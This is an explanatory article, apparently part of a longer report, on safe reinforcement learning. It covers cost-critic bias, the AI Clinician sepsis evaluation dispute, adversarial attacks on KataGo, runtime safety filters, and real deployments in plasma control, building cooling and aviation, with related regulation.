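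*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) works around this by computing C from the costs of recent episodes. The penalty on cost then keeps rising until the measured cost falls to 25, so a uniform 20% error would no longer matter. An uneven error still would, because if the critic underestimates the cost of one action, a higher penalty makes that action look even better than the alternatives. Measuring costs also requires running the policy, which may be what the developer is trying to avoid.

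### Why cost critics predict too little

Cost estimates tend to be too low for the same reason that reward estimates tend to be too high. When the cost limit is binding, the actor is trained to choose actions with low predicted costs, and many of those predictions are low by mistake. Wu and colleagues checked this in a constrained version of SAC by running the current policy for 100 episodes and comparing its actual costs with the critic's predictions. The critic severely underestimated the costs, and the policy often exceeded the limit.

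Fresh data does not remove the bias. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two on-policy methods, which learn from fresh data, and measured each true cost over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated costs during training.

Rare costs make the bias worse, because a critic trained on few collisions learns mostly from examples with zero cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found that the critic underestimated costs early in training on simulated navigation tasks, and that agents exceeded their cost limit during the same period. They concluded that this bias, rather than the agent's exploration, was the main obstacle in tasks with sparse costs.

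### How often agents exceed the limit

Many of these tests use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. In the paper that introduced it, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), seven of eight constrained methods exceeded the limit on safety violations in a button-pressing task by 13% to 119%. The eighth stayed within the limit but earned almost no reward.

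*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports newer measurements on ten tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. In the table, "Lagrangian" methods adjust the penalty weight roughly as described above, and "PID" methods also account for past violations and how fast the cost is changing. WCSAC uses a cautious cost critic, and SL-SAC is the paper's own method.

| Method | Tasks with average cost above 25 | Highest average cost |
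|---|---|---|
| SAC, Lagrangian | 4 of 10 | 29.3 |
| TD3, Lagrangian | 2 of 10 | 36.2 |
| SAC, PID | 3 of 10 | 48.5 |
| TD3, PID | 5 of 10 | 56.2 |
| WCSAC | 1 of 10 | 29.1 |
| SL-SAC | 0 of 10 | 19.2 |

Some failures don't show up in the averages. On Hopper, SL-SAC had an average cost of 12.5 with a spread of ±23.4 between runs. Costs can't be negative, so at least one run must have had a cost far above 25.

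Caution also reduces return. On a task of steering to a goal, WCSAC had a cost of 3.2 and a return of 5.5, while the Lagrangian version of SAC had a cost of 20.0 and a return of 15.0. Both costs were within the limit, so WCSAC's return was almost two-thirds lower in exchange for safety that the limit did not require.

Li and colleagues tested much stricter limits in simulated driving. Each collision, departure from the road or serious rule violation carried a penalty of 10, and the limit on the average penalty per trip was 0.01, which allows about one such event per 1,000 trips if discounting is ignored. At an intersection without traffic lights, their method had 12 collisions and two road departures in 2,000 test trips, about seven times the limit. An on-policy method had 183 collisions. Their method also caused 1,123 unsafe events while collecting its training data, which would rule out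 learning on a real road. They trained each method only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Conservative cost critics

Wu and colleagues correct for underestimation by training several cost critics and using

average prediction + k × (standard deviation of the predictions)

If four critics predict costs of 18, 20, 22 and 24, the average is 21 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. With k = 2, adding two standard deviations to the average gives an estimate of 25.5. If the limit is 25, the penalty on cost increases even though every critic predicts less than 25. Setting k to zero led to many more violations, and on two tasks the agent never settled on a policy within the limit. Larger values of k generally lowered costs but could also reduce rewards. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same correction for learning from fixed datasets.

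The correction works only if the critics' estimates differ where they are wrong. When costs are rare, the critics may all predict costs near zero. On one such task, Wu and colleagues found that the adjusted estimate was not conservative early in training. Li and colleagues list a similar weakness in their own method, whose critics learn from closely related updates and may not differ enough in their estimates for unfamiliar actions.

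Gao and colleagues' method stores unsafe states and raises the predicted cost of similar ones, which greatly reduced violations. Adding a constant to the cost is not a reliable substitute. When Gao and colleagues tried this, a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This suggests that it matters which states a critic assigns a higher cost, as well as how much higher.

WCSAC and SL-SAC focus on bad outcomes instead of the average. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth. Its average cost of 10 meets a limit of 25. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. For the worst 20% of episodes it is 50, which exceeds the limit. But rare outcomes are harder to predict. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that the error in the estimated CVaR is at most δ/√ε, where ε is the share of outcomes it averages and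 δ is the typical error in the predicted distribution of costs. With δ = 5 and ε = 0.2, a predicted CVaR of 25 guarantees only that the true one is below about 36.

Wu and colleagues also tried their method on a real advertising platform, where it set bids for 47,244 advertisers and could update its policy only once a week. In the fourth week, it missed 17.3% of advertisers' return targets, compared with 19.5–23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in far more revenue. Conservative critics can therefore help outside simulators, but a 17.3% failure rate would be unacceptable in most safety-critical uses.

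### The sepsis study

In medicine, developers can rarely run an untested policy to measure the harm it causes. The best-known example is sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that doctors give intravenous fluids and, if these don't restore blood pressure, add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. It reports that the right balance between the two is still uncertain and that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

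In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which learned doses of both treatments from hospital records. It sorted patients into 750 states, made a decision every four hours and was rewarded according to whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Digital Health's *Imperial College scientists create AI system to help treat sepsis* (2018) reported that it learned from about 100,000 records and that its decisions were said to match or beat the doctors' 98% of the time.

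No patient had received treatment from the system, so this claim rested on *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced. The researchers used *weighted importance sampling*. Each patient i has an outcome Gᵢ and a weight ρᵢ, the product of the importance ratios for all the treatment decisions. The estimate is

(sum of ρᵢ Gᵢ) / (sum of ρᵢ)

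so patients count for more if their treatment resembled what the system would have recommended.

This estimate can be badly wrong if doctors never treated some kinds of patients the way the new policy would. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are severely ill. Doctors give all 60 a drug, and 36 survive. They give it to half of the 40 mildly ill patients, and 18 survive in each half, so 72 patients survive in total. To evaluate a policy of never giving the drug, the method assigns a weight of 0 to everyone who received it and a weight of 2 to the 20 who did not. The estimated survival rate is (2 × 18)/(2 × 20) = 90%, compared with 72% under the doctors' treatment. But the 90% comes only from mildly ill patients, and the data don't show how severely ill patients would do without the drug. The weights average 0.4 instead of the expected 1, which is a warning sign, but dividing by their sum hides it.

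### The dispute over the evaluation

A 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues reported this kind of result. In most of their tests, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's score could not have the same cause, because on average it recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than the doctors gave.

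The reply rules out the simplest explanation, that the system looked good because it recommended no treatment. But the system's score depended on patients whose doctors happened to agree with it, and patients had an average of 14.4 decision points. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 would match it on 14 decisions in a row, or about six in a dataset of 100,000. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that both the method and the confidence intervals can be biased.

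The system could recommend only doses that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose, which makes extrapolation less of a concern there. In the other 237 states, at most 5% of patients had received it.

Komorowski and colleagues responded to doubts about their model of how patients change over time by simulating 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' policy. The model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. This is a good test of the model under the doctors' decisions, but it can't show whether the model is right about patients treated differently.

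Jeter and colleagues also considered the four-hour steps too long for reacting to a fall in blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse but said that the available data limited the choice. They defended rewarding survival instead of blood pressure, because treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival. They also objected that the results were weak evidence about the original system, because Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

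### What hospital records leave out

Even perfect importance weights would not correct for information that the doctors had but the records lack. Suppose half the patients in one of the 750 states look sicker in a way that nobody records. Doctors give only these patients a vasopressor, and 40% of them die. Without it, 60% would die. The other patients have a 10% death rate either way. The records show 40% mortality with the drug and 10% without it, so withholding it appears much safer. But withholding it from everyone would raise mortality in this state from 25% to 35%, and more records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

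The May 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says that reinforcement learning models rely on there being no such unmeasured confounding, an assumption that rarely holds. It advises treating most of their outputs as hypotheses and says the systems need prospective tests with safety-focused outcomes before they guide treatment.

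Better algorithms solve only part of this problem. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, another retrospective study, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose steroid doses and checked the results on a second hospital database. This method discourages doses that the records don't support, but it can't detect when doctors chose the supported doses for unrecorded reasons. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) write that, without a standard procedure, earlier clinical work often used methods that can produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

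### Testing at the bedside

Hospitals have tested the AI Clinician, but have not used it to guide treatment. In 2019 its developers described it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a later UK study as a "passive evaluation" in a working environment.

A second study, planned for two London hospital trusts, asked clinicians what they thought of the system's suggestions. According to MedPath, the questions included whether a suggested dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, whether the clinician would change the prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry, describes an observational study with a planned enrolment of 64. It lists the study as due to finish in June 2023 and its status as unknown.

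These questions can expose recommendations that doctors consider dangerous, but they can't show that the system saves lives, because a policy that improves on current practice must sometimes disagree with it. Showing that would take a trial comparing outcomes for patients treated with and without the system's advice. Its results would also depend on how doctors respond to the advice, which Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) study in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

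### How KataGo loses at Go

Unlimited practice and real outcomes do not guarantee accurate values either. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human professional. It plays against itself and learns to predict each game's final result, so its training targets are real outcomes rather than its own estimates.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program learned to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then to surround and capture the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the group.

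The attack could beat KataGo even when the program looked further ahead, using 10 million *visits* per move. A visit is one step of its search through possible continuations. The search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it can repeat the network's mistake many times. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

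KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved versions by training the attacker further. A new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added more positions, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move. This attacker used a larger, oblong ring that a human player could easily have dealt with. It won less often than the original attack had against the undefended program, so the extra training had made attacks harder but had not removed the weakness.

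Removing the instability caused by the deadly triad would not have prevented these losses. KataGo's values are accurate in the positions that usually arise in self-play, which rarely include a ring of stones threatened with capture. The attacker searches for positions where the values are wrong, much as training pushes an actor toward actions that its critic overrates.

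## Safeguards around learned controllers

A policy with fixed parameters can't diverge in use, and developers often discard the critic when training ends. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, used a critic with 718,337 parameters to train a policy with 266,280, but installed only the policy on the tokamak. Unstable training therefore threatens safety when it produces a bad policy that passes its tests, or when it occurs in a system that keeps learning during use.

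The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a frozen system *learned AI* and one that still changes *learning AI*. Inspectors can examine learned AI before anyone relies on it, but they can't examine every future version of learning AI. The safety case for learning AI therefore has to cover the learning process, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

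But a frozen policy can become wrong when conditions change. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe sensors that drift out of calibration and chillers that lose efficiency as dirt builds up, then recover as soon as someone cleans them. They retrained every day, but each retraining produced a new frozen policy that could itself be bad.

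### Simulation and selection

The most common safeguard is to train in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and then keep the policy that does best in tests. This works if the simulator behaves like the real system and the tests include the situations that matter.

Developers can allow for some of the simulator's errors. Degrave and colleagues did not know the exact electrical resistance or pressure of the plasma they wanted to control, so they drew new values for each simulated episode and hid them from the policy, which had to learn to work across the whole range. They also ended an episode with a large penalty if it reached conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, so the policy learned to avoid those conditions.

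Choosing among many policies also makes the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose 100 policies all crash in 2% of flights, and a developer tests each one on 100 simulated flights. Each has a 13% chance of no crashes, so about 13 policies will look flawless. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen policy again on new flights. About 3,000 flights without a crash would show with 95% confidence that it crashes in fewer than one flight in 1,000, but only in the simulated conditions.

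### A trusted backup controller

*Runtime assurance* puts a separate filter between the policy and the machine to check each command and replace any that would be unsafe. The simplest kind, called *Simplex*, switches to a backup controller that engineers already trust. The 2021 tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* presents this separation as a way to use new controllers sooner, because methods for verifying them usually lag years or decades behind.

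Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². The backup controller brakes as hard as possible, which stops the vehicle from speed v in v²/10 metres, or 40 metres at 20 m/s. If the filter checks the vehicle every 0.1 seconds, it must take over when the wall is about 44 metres away, because the policy might accelerate until the next check. By then the vehicle would have moved 2.025 metres and would be travelling at 20.5 m/s, so it would need another 42.025 metres to stop.

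This guarantee doesn't depend on the policy. Even if a network with absurd values sent random commands, the vehicle would still stop in time. But the engineers must know the vehicle's position, speed and braking strength. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², stopping takes 67 metres, and a vehicle that starts braking at 44 metres hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

A learned controller also needs a safe backup. A vehicle can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a doctor can't put a patient with sepsis into a safe state by withholding treatment.

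A filter can also affect what an agent learns. If the agent trains with the filter active, dangerous commands have no bad consequences, so the policy may come to depend on the filter. Removing the filter later, or installing the policy on a machine with a different filter, could be dangerous.

### Shields

A *shield* blocks any action that could lead to breaking a formal rule. Suppose a tank must never hold more than 10 litres. An open inlet adds 2 litres per step and has to stay open for two steps. If the tank holds 7 litres, opening the inlet brings it to 9 after one step, which is allowed, but to 11 after the second. The shield therefore has to block the inlet from opening whenever the tank holds more than 6 litres.

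To find such limits, a designer lists the forbidden states and works backwards. The designer adds any state from which no action is sure to avoid the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. In use, the shield removes every action that might lead to a listed state. It can also do this during training, so the agent can explore without entering a forbidden state.

The designer needs a model that includes everything that could happen next, though not necessarily how likely each outcome is. If the inlet sometimes sticks open for a third step and the model leaves this out, the tank can overflow. The model must also be small enough to search, and ten measurements with 100 possible levels each would give 10²⁰ states, which is too many.

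Rules can also conflict. Luo and colleagues had 59 rules for the settings of one cooling system, and sometimes no combination of settings satisfied them all. They had to work out with the building's managers which rules were necessary.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions avoid listing states, which makes them better suited to continuous quantities such as speed. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The method also needs a model of how the system moves. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses the standard form

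dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, u is the command, f describes how the system moves without a command and g describes the command's effect. The filter allows a command only if

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h would change. The inequality lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the system never crosses the edge. The positive constant α sets how quickly the system may approach the edge.

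For the vehicle, let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed. Using h = d would not work, because the distance shrinks at the rate v whatever the current acceleration, so the inequality would put no limit on the command. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this:

h = d − v²/10

If u is the acceleration and α is 1 per second, the inequality becomes

u ≤ 5 (h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s this gives:

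| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter sends the permitted command closest to the policy's output. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 60 metres, the filter sends 0, but it passes gentle braking through unchanged. The vehicle slows gradually, whereas a Simplex filter would do nothing until 44 metres and then brake as hard as possible.

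The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, so a real filter needs a margin for the time between checks. The proof also fails if f or g is wrong, as on the wet road, and it requires that some command always satisfy the inequality. For example, if a second rule forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² because another vehicle is close behind, no command is acceptable at 40 metres.

A suitable h is hard to write down for a plasma or a patient. An engineer could train a network to approximate it, but the guarantee would then depend on the network being right everywhere, and cost critics have the same weakness.

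### Verifying the network

A frozen network is a fixed formula, so a program can try to prove properties of its outputs, such as that no reading within a given range produces a command above a limit. One method calculates a range for each unit's output, layer by layer. This is fast, but the ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose two ReLU units both compute max(0, x), and the network outputs their difference, which is always zero. If x is between 0 and 1, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so this method can show only that the difference is between −1 and 1.

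A ReLU network is linear for any fixed set of active units, so an exact verifier can check each combination of active and inactive units separately. A network with three layers of 256 units has up to 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations, or about 10²³¹. Verifiers can rule out most of them in groups, but the computation still grows quickly with the size of the network.

Limits on a single command also don't prove that the vehicle will stop in time. To prove that, the verifier has to combine the network with a model of the vehicle and follow both through many steps, and any excess caution builds up with each step. If the network sees the road through a camera, the engineer would also have to define every image that could show a wall, which nobody knows how to do. The proof covers only one set of weights, so a system that retrains daily would need a new proof every day.

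### Plasma control

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Degrave and colleagues trained policies for the TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. Each policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Their algorithm, MPO, is an actor-critic method that learns from a replay buffer, so training involved all three parts of the deadly triad. Training used 5,000 copies of a simulator and usually took one to three days.

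Most of the safeguards were part of training. An episode ended with a large penalty if the policy exceeded an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current. Before each experiment, the researchers checked that the installed policy could always respond within 50 microseconds. A conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the policy.

In the main test, the policy changed the plasma's current, shape and position over about a second. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Another policy kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 0.2 seconds of its test.

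These are impressive results for policies that had never controlled a real plasma. But a penalty during training teaches a policy to avoid a limit and doesn't block a command that would exceed it. The evidence on repeatability is also limited. The researchers ran one controller twice, and it behaved similarly in both runs before they turned on extra heating in the second. They left a mathematical analysis of robustness to future work.

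Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) later worked on preventing tearing instability in fusion plasmas (*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*). Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) returned to the same tokamak, TCV, to study how to ramp a plasma down reliably (*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*).

### Cooling two buildings

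Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so their system, BCOOLER, learned on the real equipment. It chooses settings directly from its value networks, without a separate policy. Every five minutes, it compares up to 100,000 combinations of settings and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, so errors in the networks directly affect the building.

BCOOLER was trained without bootstrapping. Each of its networks learned to predict the average power the plant actually used over the next 15 minutes. One reason for this choice was that off-policy training is known to cause problems with recorded data. As a result, BCOOLER can't look further than 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller should not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run.

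A standard accuracy test missed a serious fault. The old controller had rarely changed some settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use well while ignoring the settings altogether, which made them useless for choosing settings. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as a chiller's temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. This comparison became the main test that a new model had to pass before deployment. The researchers fixed the fault partly by selecting the networks' inputs. They also trained only on data that BCOOLER had collected, although the old controller had supplied about ten times as much.

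BCOOLER had several other safeguards:

- It never chose settings that broke any of the 59 rules.
- It also had to respect 24 limits on later measurements, such as water temperature. It predicted these with ten networks and added a margin that grew with their disagreement.
- The old controller took over if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable settings. Engineers could also switch BCOOLER off, and only a person could switch it back on.

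BCOOLER and the old controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at a university and 13% less in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. The trials were too short to show which safeguards mattered. Rawat counts them as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, and does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning.

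### A racing drone and a fighter jet

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift in simulation with an on-policy method. They then flew it on the real track, measured how its sensors and movements differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and trained Swift further.

Swift won 15 of 25 drone races against three human champions. It lost eight races, almost a third of the total, through collisions (four with the opponent and four with a gate), and only two by being slower. Its policy takes no account of the opponent, so it doesn't slow down to reduce the risk of a crash when it has a clear lead. A change in lighting can also make it fail, because it relies on the track looking as it did in training. These weaknesses are tolerable in a drone race but would be unacceptable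 in a passenger aircraft.

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified for testing software. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, describes training agents with reinforcement learning in simulated dogfights and testing them in stages before flight. The program included 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, Edwards Air Force Base reports. The aircraft then flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres.

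The backup controller was human. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the X-62A carried two pilots in the run-up to the dogfights, whose results are classified. According to DVIDS, a US military news service, the pilots never had to use the safety switch during them. That is encouraging, but it also means the dogfights did not test whether a pilot could take over in time. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in about 1.1 seconds.

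### Successes are easier to find than failures

Published deployments show that learned controllers can work, but not how often they do, because teams rarely publish projects that failed. If 40 teams tried to put a learned controller into use and only the ten that succeeded published, every paper would describe a success even though three-quarters of the projects had failed. Luo and colleagues note that most earlier research on reinforcement learning for heating and cooling had been tested only in simulation.

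The projects that succeeded also had favourable conditions. Three could train in a good simulator. The fourth had no such simulator, but it controlled a cooling system, where a poor setting mostly wastes energy, and a working controller was ready to take over. Developers of a sepsis treatment policy have neither a good simulator nor a setting where mistakes do so little harm.

### What aviation regulators ask

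Aviation engineers normally trace every requirement for an aircraft to the part or line of code that meets it. They cannot do this with a network's weights, so the FAA considers its existing software guidance inadequate for learned systems. Its roadmap requires safety assurance for each new version of a frozen system. It treats systems that learn in operation as a research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as repeated certification. It also advises starting with functions whose failure would do little harm.

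This division depends on whether a system still changes, not how it learned, so a frozen policy from reinforcement learning would count as learned AI. But a developer still wouldn't know from this what evidence would be enough. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning lists supervised and unsupervised learning as examples of relevant techniques. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, assesses runtime assurance among other methods and still recommends new AI-specific standards.

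The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further on reinforcement learning, but only in draft guidance. Its proposed rules of November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its guidance paper on AI (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and was open for comment until 12 August.

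Guidance can affect certification before it becomes law. EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* reports that the agency had already applied its first two guidance papers to certification projects, through requirements written for each project. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed reinforcement learning among emerging technologies.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. The article sets no separate rules for reinforcement learning and no maximum failure rate.

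None of these requirements apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the law firm Steptoe gives the date as 2 August 2028.

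The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the main ways a system can be classed as high-risk. According to its introduction, a system meant only to optimise performance or automate a task doesn't fulfil a safety function. This seems to exclude a cooling controller intended only to save energy. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 in some product areas if existing law already gives equal protection.

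Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 15 is not among the few articles of the Act that apply directly to aircraft and other products in the same group. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15, so the requirements are meant to apply to aircraft through aviation rules. The proposed rules do not yet cover reinforcement learning.
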